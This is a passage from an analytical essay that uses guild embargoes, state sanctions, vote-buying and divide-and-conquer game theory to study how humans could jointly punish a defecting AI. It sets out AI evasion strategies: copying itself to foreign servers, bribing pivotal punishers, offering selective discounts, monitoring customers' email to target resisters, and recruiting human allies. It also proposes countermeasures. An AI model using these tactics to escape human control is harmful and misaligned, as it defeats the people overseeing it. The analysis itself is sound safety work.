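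Greif and his coauthors conclude that a guild may have to punish its own members. Guilds could often do this because towns gave them exclusive rights to local retail trade and exemption from tolls, which a merchant who broke an embargo abroad could lose. Under Flemish regulations of 1240, the other merchants could not trade, eat or lodge with anyone who defied the guild's decisions. Those who did so anyway paid a fine of 5 shillings, so the rules penalized people who failed to punish as well as the original offender.

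Genoa held its own merchants to its embargo of Tabriz, in Persia. In 1343, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on the way to China and went home through Tabriz. His father had to justify the journey before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

### The Hanse's embargoes of Bruges

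German merchants lacked such discipline at first. They obtained extensive privileges in the Flemish trading city of Bruges in 1252 and organized themselves there in a Kontor, a trading office with elected aldermen. Any German merchant in the city could join. The Kontor could coordinate members in Bruges, but it could not penalize them in their home towns or stop other German merchants from coming during an embargo.

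In 1280, after repeated abuses, the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to nearby Aardenburg. They returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans. Greif attributes the difference to organization, since the Germans, unlike the Italians and Spaniards, could not hold their own members to an embargo.

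The German towns acquired the ability to enforce a joint embargo during a conflict with Norway. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway, and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the others excluded its merchants from every German Kontor (a trading post abroad). Norway ran short of food and gave in. Expelling a town became common enough to have its own name, *Verhansung*.

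The Germans left Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, but the other foreign merchants did not join them. This time Bruges kept to the agreement, and trade expanded for about fifty years.

The third embargo followed a dispute over losses that German merchants had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hanse, an association of German trading towns, held its first general assembly and took control of the Kontor in Bruges. The Hanse declared an embargo in 1358 and threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke it. Kampen, which was outside the Hanse, accepted Bruges's offer of trading privileges, but Cologne, a member, refused the privileges Bruges offered it.

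Grain became scarce in Bruges, and by the summer of 1360 the Flemings had accepted almost all the Hanse's demands, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*. The new privileges were so detailed that Bruges had little room to interpret them in its own favor.

The sequence fits the model well, because the Germans' results improved as their control over their own members grew. But the evidence is only three embargoes of one city, and other things changed between them. A city that imports its grain is also unusually vulnerable to an embargo. The Hanse's power did not last. In the 1450s merchants widely ignored another embargo of Flanders, the Kontor returned in 1457 having gained little, and the Hanse never embargoed Flanders again.

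The Hanse is a useful precedent because it had no government above it. Zoomer (2024), in *To his utter undoing in this world*, notes that its towns were subjects of different princes and often had different interests. Its offices in London and Bruges threatened members with fines and expulsion if they took disputes with one another to foreign courts. The surviving records contain few such cases, which suggests that most members valued their privileges enough to comply. Cologne protested to the English king when one of its merchants had a fellow citizen arrested in London in 1459. Expelling members can thus partly replace enforcement by a state, at least while membership remains valuable.

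### Did the guilds really protect merchants?

Dessí and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject this account of why guilds arose. They argue that most merchant guilds never did much trade abroad, and that all of them paid local rulers for monopolies at home. In their view, rulers supported guilds as a cheap way to tax local trade. Guilds also caused some of the insecurity they supposedly protected merchants from, because rival guilds fought each other in foreign ports.

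The evidence on boycotts matters more here than the origin of guilds. Most large trading centers had half a dozen or more foreign guilds. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When the Venetians boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller trading nations continued the trade. Smuggling from Hanse towns and others weakened even the 1358 embargo of Bruges. No one could discipline the guilds the way each guild could discipline its own members.

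Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a partial embargo by a large enough guild could have some effect, especially if the guild controlled goods without close substitutes. The embargo of Bruges succeeded even though some merchants kept trading with the city. The number of merchants who keep trading with the target therefore matters less than whether they can supply what it needs.

von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, question the model itself. It assumes that cheating one merchant saves the ruler the average cost of protection, 5 marks in the example. But the last merchant to arrive adds only 0.1 marks of trade. If protecting that extra trade is all the ruler saves, his gain is 0.005 marks, less than the loss of about 0.045 from the merchant's departure. A single victim's boycott would then be enough, and the guild would be unnecessary. This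 objection works for a ruler who neglects to protect merchants but not for one who robs them, because a robber gains the value of the goods. von der Fehr and Harbord agree that single boycotts fail in that case.

They also argue that guilds could maintain an embargo without coercing their members. Medieval embargoes usually ended when the ruler paid compensation. Suppose the guild promises to end the embargo as soon as he pays, and he can afford to do so. A lone embargo-breaker's trade is then worth very little to him compared with the return of all the merchants, so he would rather rob the breaker, pay the guild and get everyone back. Merchants who foresee this stay away for their own safety. The same applies to a sizeable group of breakers, as long as they don't form a guild of their own.

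That proviso matters in a port with six rival guilds. Compensation also has to be worth something after the embargo ends. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz promised to repay the Genoese for the goods he had confiscated. They lifted their embargo and returned, but attackers then robbed many of them and killed others, and the Genoese lost 200,000 lire. The argument supports an embargo that an AI can end by paying a clearly stated amount of compensation, rather than permanent exile, provided that the AI pays before people resume trading with it.

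Gelderblom (2014), in *Thinking about Cities of Commerce*, gives competition a larger role, arguing that Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam treated merchants well because each feared losing them to the others. Even merchants who never moved had this influence, because they could have left. On this account, people's best protection is having somewhere else to go. Customers who can switch easily between AI suppliers would have some of this protection without organizing, though only against an AI that still wanted their business.

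### How often sanctions between states succeed

Modern states withhold trade from one another far more often than the Hanse did. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott scored each case of sanctions on two scales from 1 to 4, one for how far the target gave way and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded, or about a third. The proportion was about the same in the 2007 edition of their study, which covered 204 cases.

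In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18 cases. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession demanded. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. His count would reduce the success rate to less than 5%.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as success. Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had counted cases in which sanctions helped, often alongside other pressure, while Pape counted only those in which sanctions worked without force. Pape's figure is therefore more useful for judging whether an embargo can replace force, and the higher figure for judging an embargo combined with police raids and shutdowns.

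The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers many more cases. Its fourth release, in 2024, lists more than 1,500 from 1950 to 2023. Its success ratings rely largely on official government statements. In the 2020 data, the success rate rose until 1995 and fell afterwards, even as states used sanctions more often.

None of these success rates measures deterrence well. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a list of imposed sanctions contains mainly the targets that were willing to risk them. Even if only a third of imposed sanctions succeed, or only 5%, the threat of sanctions may still have deterred many governments. The lists do show that trade sanctions alone often fail to change the mind of a determined target that has already defected.

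### Coalitions, and the states that profit from them

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) studied how governments persuade others to join their sanctions. In 99 cases since 1945, she found more cooperation when the leading country visibly bore costs and when an international institution was involved. The costs are evidence that the leader won't quietly drop the sanctions, so other countries run less risk of having to punish alone. Institutions let governments link sanctions to other negotiations. During the Falklands War in 1982, the European Community banned imports from Argentina at Britain's request. Italy and Ireland withdrew after a month, but most members continued. Martin argues that Britain kept their support partly because they were negotiating the Community's budget at the same time.

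Sanctions do not always work better when more countries join. Daniel Drezner noted in 2000 that earlier statistical studies had found less success when more countries cooperated. This may be because governments seek many partners only in difficult cases, or weaken their demands to attract them. Drezner found that the main problem came after the agreement, when governments gave in to domestic pressure or the chance of profit and resumed trading. Coalitions supported by an international organization held together better and were more effective, while those without that support often did worse than a single country acting alone.

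This result fits the history of the Kontor in Bruges, which brought many merchants together before it could enforce its decisions on them. It also suggests that the members of a hastily formed alliance against an AI may rely on one another's promises and fail to prepare for the first member to leave.

Countries outside the coalition have the clearest opportunity to break an embargo. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes states that break sanctions for profit from those that do it for political reasons. The United Arab Emirates profited from trade with Iran while the United States tried to isolate Iran, whereas the Soviet Union supported Cuba at great expense to itself. Early found that commercial sanctions-busters were often American allies, because their firms had good trading connections and the United States was reluctant to punish them. The Hanse could expel Bremen, but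 a sanctioning state may need the offending ally for something more important than the embargo.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, most European countries stopped buying its seaborne crude, and Russia sold it elsewhere at a discount. India had bought very little Russian oil before the invasion, but soon got more than a third of its imported crude from Russia. In August 2025, the United States penalized India for these purchases with an extra 25% tariff on its goods, which brought the total on many of them to 50%. It did not impose a similar penalty on China, which bought more Russian oil than India did.

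In October 2025 the United States also sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Within weeks, the discount on Russia's main export crude at Russian ports had widened to more than $20 a barrel. Some of the discount covered longer voyages and legal risk, but the rest was a gain for buyers who kept buying when others stopped, as we would expect from the table of medieval merchants. Russia's finance ministry reported oil and gas revenue of about 8.5 trillion roubles for 2025, down about 24% from 2024. Lower world prices and a stronger rouble caused part of the fall. The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia but did not end it in 2025.

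### An embargo on an AI

People can embargo an AI that needs chips, electricity, human labor or customers. As with Bruges, the embargo hurts its target only while enough people take part, and the suppliers that still sell to the AI can charge more as their number falls. If an AI pays 100 for computing power that is worth 300 to it, a data centre that defies the embargo can charge nearly 300. The organizers therefore have to plan for suppliers to receive better offers than ever before once the embargo starts to work.

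The four needs differ in how many people have to cooperate to withhold them. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so an embargo on new ones needs few members, like the agreement among ten large firms in the earlier example. Chips can still get through, however. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls, some at prices well above those in America. An embargo on new chips would also act slowly, because an AI could keep running on those already installed.

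Cutting off electricity or existing servers works immediately, but thousands of companies in many countries can supply them. There are even more customers, and each is worth very little to a large AI, like the thousandth merchant in the model. A customer boycott would therefore depend most on an organization that can announce it and penalize those who break it. It would need a benefit to withhold, as the guilds withheld access to their home markets. For example, an insurers' association could refuse cover to any member firm that supplied an AI under embargo.

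The guild's success also depended on which side could move. The merchants could take their goods to Aardenburg, while Bruges had to stay and wait for grain. With an AI, the target of the embargo may be the side that can move. Unlike a ruler, an AI with access to servers abroad might copy itself and move to another jurisdiction within seconds, before the people around it had agreed on an embargo. The embargo would then be only as strong as its weakest participant. Restrictions that keep an AI from copying itself, or an owner who can withdraw it, would preserve some of the merchants' advantage.

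An AI may also be able to wait longer. Hunger limited how long Norway and Bruges could hold out, but a copy of an AI stored on a disk needs no supplies. The AI loses income and opportunities while it is inactive, which punishes it if it is impatient, but the people enforcing the embargo also keep losing money. The German merchants stayed away from Bruges for about two years at a time. An AI that expected its embargo to last no longer than that might store a copy of itself and wait, or spend the time offering each supplier a private deal.

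## A ruler who divides the citizens

Some medieval merchants broke embargoes because an embargo made trade with its target more profitable. A target can also divide its punishers on purpose, by harming some and giving others a share of the proceeds. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) studies this tactic in a game between a sovereign and two groups of citizens. The sovereign can take property from either group, and he fails only if both groups resist. An AI would be in the same position if it cheated its customers in one country, gave customers in another a discount, and could survive a boycott by either country alone.

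### One victim and one beneficiary

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give the game these payoffs, in the order sovereign, group A, group B:

| | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sovereign takes nothing** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Takes from A and pays B** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
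| **Takes from both** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the sovereign takes from a group, the group loses 6 but he gains only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. If he takes from A alone, he passes 1 of the 3 to B. He can also take from B alone and pass 1 to A, which swaps the two groups' payoffs. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it works.

If the sovereign takes from both groups, they are in a stag hunt, where each does better by resisting if the other resists too, but worse if it resists alone. If he takes only from A, B gets 9 by standing aside, 7 by joining A's resistance and 8 by resisting alone, so it stands aside whatever A does. A can foresee this and doesn't resist, because it would lose 1 by resisting alone.

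When people who care only about their own payoffs play the game once, it has three equilibria in which nobody chooses at random: the sovereign takes from both groups and neither resists, he takes only from A, or he takes only from B. He takes from at least one group in all three, although the three players' payoffs total 22 when he takes from neither group, 19 when he takes from one and 16 when he takes from both.

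Repetition makes peace possible. In the equilibrium that Weingast describes, both groups resist every seizure, whoever the victim is. If either group ever fails to resist, they stop defending each other and the sovereign takes from both from then on. When A resists, B gains 2 at once by standing aside, because it gets 9 rather than 7. It then loses 6 in every later round, because it gets 2 rather than 8. B therefore helps A if

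6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

which requires a discount factor δ of only 0.25. Even rather impatient citizens could deter the sovereign in this way.

However, permanent division is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the groups may disagree about whether the sovereign has done wrong. Weingast's remedy is a publicly agreed limit, such as a constitution or a pact between rival elites. When the sovereign crosses it, each group knows it should resist and expects the other to do the same. In the 1680s, for example, the English Crown drove the Whigs out of local government with the support of their Tory rivals. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and both parties helped to remove him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed things a king must not do, so that either party could recognize an offence against the other.

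Such a limit has to be easy for everyone to observe. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) considers citizens who can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel. If they each judge the government by their own welfare, they find it hard to coordinate, because they can't be sure what the others have experienced. A cancelled election is much clearer, because everyone sees it at the same time. For an AI, "no copies on servers outside the owner's control" would be a better limit than "fair treatment of customers", if inspectors can check it. Governments would also have to agree beforehand that a breach in one country requires a response in all of them.

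### What happened in the laboratory

B can use a limit to decide when to act, but B must also believe that A would return the favour. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) tested whether talking helps. Students played the game in groups of three, with one leader and two responders. The groups changed every round, so nobody could build up an understanding with a partner.

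If all players are selfish, talk should make no difference, because B does better by standing aside no matter what he has promised. In fact, leaders took nothing only 7% of the time when responders could not communicate, compared with 25% to 37% when they could, depending on when they exchanged messages. But when leaders could read the messages, responders changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims.

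Cason and Mui's 2012 paper, which they published in 2014, adds repetition. They ran new sessions with 378 students and compared them with sessions from the first study. Some groups stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In a third version, each round had a one in eight chance of being the last, so a group lasted eight rounds on average. In half of the versions, the responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, after seeing what the leader had done. The table gives the results after round 20:

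| Groups | Leader took from someone, no messages | Leader took from someone, with messages | Both resisted division, no messages | Both resisted division, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Random length | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

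Repetition alone helped much less than Weingast's equilibrium would suggest. It clearly reduced seizures only in the groups that lasted 50 rounds, and leaders in those groups still took from someone about two thirds of the time. Letting strangers send each other a single non-binding message worked about as well. Combining repetition with messages worked best, but leaders in the most successful version still took from someone in 44% of rounds.

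Leaders quickly learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, the two responders jointly resisted 69% of attempts to take from both of them. After that, about 95% of all seizures took from one responder and benefited the other.

The beneficiary's message mattered far more than the victim's. The two resisted together between 1% and 4% of the time when only the victim said he would resist, and between 48% and 70% of the time when both said so. People expect a victim to be angry, so his message adds little. A beneficiary who promises to resist is offering to give up money to help somebody else. Cason and Mui think beneficiaries make such promises because some people dislike the leader's conduct even when they profit from it.

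Repetition helped so little partly because the leader can also use it. He can remember which beneficiary opposed him and make that person the next victim. Among the eight-round games in which the leader kept taking from someone almost throughout, Cason and Mui found nine where only the beneficiary resisted in the first round. In eight of those, the leader then targeted that beneficiary. To test whether fear of this kept beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. The share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

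An AI that runs its customers' email and accounts would have the same advantages as a leader who reads the messages and remembers the labels. It could see which of its favored customers was considering a boycott and withdraw that customer's discount first. Firms planning a joint response would need a way to talk that doesn't pass through the AI.

The experiments probably overstate how much a sympathetic beneficiary could achieve in a large group. With only two responders, one beneficiary's promise determines whether resistance can work. In a crowd, hundreds of beneficiaries would have to make similar promises and believe one another.

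### Bribes that nobody collects

The leader in these experiments paid his beneficiary every time. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published in a journal in 2007) shows that a suitably worded promise can buy a whole group's votes for almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours vote on whether to sell a green area to a developer at a very low price. Each would lose θ from the sale, and two votes are enough to approve it. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus θ if his vote is decisive.

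Each neighbour then has a reason to vote yes whatever he expects from the others. If the other two vote the same way, his vote doesn't change the result, and he can take the penny for voting yes. If they split, his yes vote decides the sale, and the developer makes up his loss. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays three pennies in total.

The method works for groups of any size and for any majority rule short of unanimity. It also works if the developer makes her offers in secret, because a neighbour who always does better by voting yes doesn't need to know what she promised the others. She can succeed even if she gains very little and the neighbours lose a great deal, whereas if one person owned the land, she would have to pay him at least what he lost.

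The same promise works against the 1,000 humans in the earlier example. The AI gains 3,000 by defecting, and 334 people have to prepare for a boycott to deter it, so it needs at least 667 of the 1,000 to stay unprepared. Suppose peace is worth 40 to each person and preparing costs 2. The AI tells each person: "If you don't prepare, and your preparing would have stopped me, I will pay you 39."

If exactly 333 others prepare, a person who also prepares secures peace and ends up with 38, after losing 2 by preparing. If he doesn't prepare, he gets 39 from the AI. In every other case, preparing loses him 2 and changes nothing else. Everybody therefore stays unprepared. No single person could then have stopped the AI, so it owes nothing. It gains 3,000, while the humans lose a peace worth 40,000 to them.

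Many of these people might not have prepared anyway, since each was so unlikely to be pivotal. The promise does the most damage to arrangements in which each person is pivotal, such as the pledge with exactly 334 signatories, because every signatory is then offered the payment. Unless something else holds the signatories to their word, they all withdraw, and none of them can collect.

An AI that couldn't treat decisive people differently would have to spend much more. To be sure of 667 people with an ordinary bribe, it would have to offer each at least 38. That comes to about 25,300, more than eight times its gain. Dal Bó finds the same contrast in his committee example, where a developer limited to ordinary bribes must compensate two of the three neighbours in full.

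The trick fails when unanimity is required, because everyone's agreement is then decisive. An AI faces this problem when any single punisher could deter it, since it must keep all of them from acting and compensate each one. The AI does best in the opposite case, where a shutdown works only if all of thirty countries join. It can promise each of two countries full compensation if that country is the only one to refuse. If both refuse, the AI pays neither.

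In a related model from *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), a vote buyer does best by publicly offering small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because he expects the proposal to pass whatever he does. Larger committees and open voting lower the buyer's costs, while diverse members combined with a demanding majority rule raise them. Adding more small customers to a boycott could therefore make it cheaper to break.

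### Contracts signed before any dispute

Long before it defects, an AI could start dividing its customers by tying them to exclusive contracts. Customers who can't switch can't join a boycott, and a rival supplier may never enter the market if too few customers are free to buy from it. In 1991 Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed how an established seller could keep out a rival this way. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected and extended the argument in 2000.

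Suppose an AI has three customers, and a rival needs at least two of them to cover its costs. If the rival entered the market, each customer would save 10 and the AI would lose 7 in earnings per customer, or 21 in all. If two customers sign exclusive contracts with the AI, the rival stays out of the market and all three pay the higher price.

If the AI offers everyone the same small payment, the outcome depends on what the customers expect of one another. Each will sign for a penny if he thinks the other two are signing, because the rival will then stay out whatever he does. But if all three expect one another to refuse, they can refuse and bring the rival in. Segal and Whinston showed that the AI doesn't need to rely on these expectations if it can make different offers to different customers. It can pay two customers 10 each, give the third nothing, and still gain 1. The two who sign are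 no worse off, and the third pays for most of the scheme.

The AI can do better still by approaching the customers one at a time. If the first refuses, the AI can afford to pay the other two 10 each to sign, so the rival would stay out anyway. The first customer may as well sign for a penny. The AI then needs only one more customer, and the second also signs for a penny because the AI could pay the third instead. The AI keeps the rival out for two pennies, and the three customers together lose 30.

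Talking helps customers less here than Cason and Mui's experiments might suggest. Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier tested exclusive contracts in the laboratory in 2009. When the seller had to offer both buyers the same terms, communication between the buyers reduced exclusion and made the seller offer more. But communication increased exclusion when the seller could offer different terms, because sellers then divided the buyers more often. Requiring an AI to offer all customers the same terms might therefore protect a future boycott more than better communication would.

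Rulers can also keep the bribe in reserve. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier used this idea in 2004 to explain how rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko in the Congo stayed in power while impoverishing their countries. In their model, two groups of producers could remove the ruler together. If one group proposes this, he punishes that group with taxes and uses the money to buy the other's support. Each group expects this response, so neither proposes removing him and he doesn't have to pay. Income from minerals or foreign aid strengthens him because it gives him more to offer. An AI with a large bank balance would have a similar reserve, so it could be dividing its opponents even if nobody saw it pay a bribe.

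### Current victims and future victims

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) applies the idea of division to people who lose their livelihoods to AI. It examines the conflict between AI companies and the people AI displaces, rather than an AI system that breaks an agreement. A "pro-human movement" wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers rather than replace them. The movement includes current victims, such as illustrators, and future victims, whose jobs are still safe. AI companies and others oppose these restrictions.

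The conflict is a series of battles. The pro-human side has m parts and its opponents have n. It wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and it loses once it has lost m more than it has won. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and the opponents have s times as much strength in total. In the basic version, the pro-human side wins any one battle with probability

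p = 1/(1 + sm/n).

If ρ stands for sm/n and isn't equal to 1, its chance of winning the whole conflict is

q = (1 − ρᵐ)/(1 − ρᵐ⁺ⁿ).

More parts allow a movement to survive more defeats, but they also make each part weaker. Against opponents in ten parts, the formula gives the following chances of victory:

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Opponents equally strong (s = 1) | Opponents four times as strong (s = 4) |
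|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% |

Some division is useful against a weak opponent, but Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a sufficiently strong one. They assume that the opponents are strong enough for this result to apply.

They then ask whether members will choose to unite. Each member can vote for greater unity, which costs everyone c at the start, or wait and see. Victory brings a member b in every later period. Any member can veto unity, so it requires everyone's consent. In terms of the discount factor, a member prefers it if

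(δ/(1 − δ)) × (b/c) × (q₁ − q₀) ≥ 1,

where q₁ is the chance of winning with greater unity and q₀ the chance without it. In the table, merging two parts into one against the stronger opponents raises the chance from 39% to 60%. If b equals c, a member agrees when δ is above about 0.82.

Park and Tegmark derive five reasons for waiting from this condition. Myopic members give too little weight to the future. Naive members underestimate what they stand to lose, so b looks small to them compared with c. Collaborationists believe they will gain from an AI victory, which makes b negative, so they would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice. Defeatists overestimate the opponents' strength and think the movement will lose either way. Complacent members underestimate that strength and expect to win without making a sacrifice.

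As evidence, the paper collects public statements by prominent people in AI that could encourage each of the five attitudes, such as Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It acknowledges that such statements don't prove an intention to divide anybody. It also describes how many digital artists dismissed image generators in 2022 and were losing work to them a year later, whereas Hollywood's writers went on strike early in 2023 and won contractual protection against AI.

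The second area is corporate campaigning. Packaging companies helped create Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements blamed litter on individuals. The plastics industry set up the Council for Solid Waste Solutions to promote recycling, although its advisers had warned executives in 1973 that sorting plastic was "infeasible". Park and Tegmark argue that both campaigns split environmentalists into those who wanted to clean up or recycle immediately and those who wanted less waste produced.

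The third area is war. In 1796, Napoleon's 38,000 troops separated the Piedmontese army from the Austrian one, which together had 52,000 men, and beat each in turn. The Ottoman Empire split its armies in the First Balkan War of 1912–13, and its enemies defeated them one after another. In North Africa, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italians, whose camps were too far apart to support each other.

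These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Park and Tegmark call the support preliminary, and the divided side lost all three battles. Testing the model would also require counting divided coalitions that won and united ones that lost. The recycling campaign may have persuaded people that plastic waste was under control without dividing anyone.

The model also leaves out free riding and choices by the opponents, both of which matter for punishing an AI. Nobody can free ride by letting the others unite, because any member can veto unity and everyone bears the burden of it. The opponents never make a choice, so they can't harm some members or pay others. Disunity comes from what the members want and believe.

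Park and Tegmark's advice to warn future victims early could work for four of the five types, because these people are impatient or mistaken about the danger. The fifth, Weingast's beneficiary, needs a different remedy. He gets 9 when the sovereign robs his neighbour and 8 when the sovereign robs nobody, so better information about the present only confirms that he is gaining. To change his mind, someone has to convince him that the sovereign will rob him later, or penalize him for standing aside.

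### When the offers fail

Secrecy protects people who prepare, because an AI can't pay a person for being decisive if it can't see who has prepared. Dal Bó finds that secret votes raise the price of bribing a committee back to full compensation for a majority. Firms could keep their spare supply contracts confidential and report them only to a trusted auditor. The public labels and fines that discourage free riders could remain, as long as the auditor waited until after the deadline and then named only the firms that had failed to prepare. The boycott itself can't be hidden from the AI, which will notice who has stopped buying.

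Binding agreements protect the group even when the AI can see everything. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has agreed to pay a fine of 6 if he doesn't prepare. Preparing costs 2, so staying unprepared costs him 4 more than preparing, whether or not he is decisive. The AI has to make up that difference for everyone it wants to keep unprepared. Bribing all 1,000 people would cost it 4,000, more than the 3,000 it would gain. Bribing fewer people doesn't help, because each person it leaves out prepares and later costs it 9. Dal Bó shows more generally that voters can raise the price of a bribe as high as they like through contracts with each other, if they have enough money and a way to enforce the contracts. He suggests that this is one use of political parties.

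The group can also decide in advance who must agree before a punishment ends. The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless all member states renew them, so Russia needs only one government to refuse. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by contrast, a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite objections from Russia and China. To escape punishment under a rule like Iran's, an AI would have to win over every country with a veto.

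People who punish on principle also limit what bribes can achieve. If 300 of the 1,000 will always prepare, the AI can still neutralize the other 700 with promises it never has to keep. But the 300 reduce its payoff by 2,700, so it gains only 300 by defecting. With 334 such people, it gains nothing by defecting, so the promises are useless.

People may also not believe the bribes an AI promises if it has broken agreements before. Dal Bó assumes that the developer keeps her word, and suggests that someone who deals with many committees over the years would do so to protect her reputation. The AI in the 1,000-human example has good reason to break its word. If exactly 333 people prepared, each of the other 667 could have stopped it by preparing, so it would owe each of them 39, or about 26,000 in total. It would have gained only 3, after losing 2,997 to the 333 boycotters. Anyone who works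 this out will expect the AI to break its promise in the one case where it has to pay.

The AI could overcome this doubt by depositing the 26,000 with someone it doesn't control, or by signing a contract that a court would enforce. If AI systems could make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, their bribes would be more believable. Lawmakers could prevent this by declaring that courts won't enforce any promise to reward people for staying out of sanctions.

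Distrust of the AI's offer doesn't by itself produce a boycott, because people still face the free-rider problem they had before the offer. Some bribes also need very little trust. For example, a discount on each month's bill reaches the customer at once, and he risks no more than a month's business if the AI stops giving it.

A customer who accepts such discounts still has to wonder whether he will be the next victim. In the sovereign's game, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that B knows A will resist. If B joins A, B gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, which has a present value of 79. If B stands aside, B gets 9 a round until the sovereign turns on B, and 2 a round afterwards. Standing aside is worth 90 if the sovereign never turns on B, but less than 79 if B sees more than about a 2% chance of betrayal in each round. Even slight distrust is therefore enough to make the beneficiary resist,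 if he is confident that the victim will resist too.

A careful AI would try to prevent that distrust by keeping separate reputations with different groups. It might defraud thousands of small firms while paying its twenty largest customers on time for years. Those twenty would have good evidence that the AI keeps its promises to customers like them. They would probably still not join in punishing it, unless they expected the AI to need them less once the small firms were gone.

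## Humans who take the other side

An AI defector may find human allies without bribing anyone. Some people might share an enemy with it, some might be attached to it, and some might believe something false that it told them. These reasons can overlap with each other and with payment, but people organizing a punishment would have to respond to each one differently. A customer who stays with the AI for a discount may leave if the other customers fine him, but a government that sees the AI as its protector against hostile neighbors may treat a fine from those neighbors as proof that they are hostile.

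The strength of the threat also depends on whether these people merely refuse to punish the AI or actively help it. In the earlier example of 1,000 humans, each punisher lowers the AI's payoff by 9 and 334 punishers are enough to deter it, so the threat still works if 666 people abstain. Now suppose that everyone who sides with the AI gives it an extra 9 once it has defected, for instance by hosting it. With 100 helpers, the AI stands to gain 3,900, and deterring it takes 434 of the other 900 people. With 334 helpers, deterring it would take 668 punishers, but only 666 people are left. A helper therefore weakens the threat twice as much as someone who abstains, because he doesn't punish the AI and also offsets the damage done by someone who does.

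### The peoples who joined Cortés

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers. The Mexica of Tenochtitlan, now Mexico City, and two allied cities ruled the Aztec Empire, the strongest power in the region. Two years later Tenochtitlan fell to an army made up almost entirely of other native peoples. Many of them came from Tlaxcala, a confederation to the east that the Mexica had never conquered.

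The Tlaxcalans first tried to destroy the Spaniards, fighting them for about two weeks in September 1519, and made peace when they couldn't win. The Tlaxcalans had been at war with the Mexica for decades, and the Mexica's subjects surrounded their territory and cut them off from salt and cotton. A few hundred Spaniards could not have defeated the empire alone. But as the anthropologist Ross Hassig has argued, their guns, crossbows and horses could break an enemy line, and a large native army could then exploit the gap.

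The Mexica tried to break up this alliance. On the night of 30 June 1520 they drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He retreated to Tlaxcala, whose army could have destroyed what was left of his force. The Mexica sent envoys to propose peace and joint action against the Spaniards. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the ruling lords refused. They had little reason to trust an enemy that had blockaded them until it needed their help. A weaker state might likewise refuse to join other governments against an AI if those governments had put pressure on it for years.

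Other peoples had their own reasons to join Cortés. Texcoco was one of the Mexica's two main allies, but one of its princes, Ixtlilxochitl, had fought for its throne against a brother backed by the Mexica ruler Moctezuma. Chalco had paid tribute to the Mexica since they conquered it in the 1460s. Several cities changed sides only in the months before the final siege, when Cortés began to seem likely to win.

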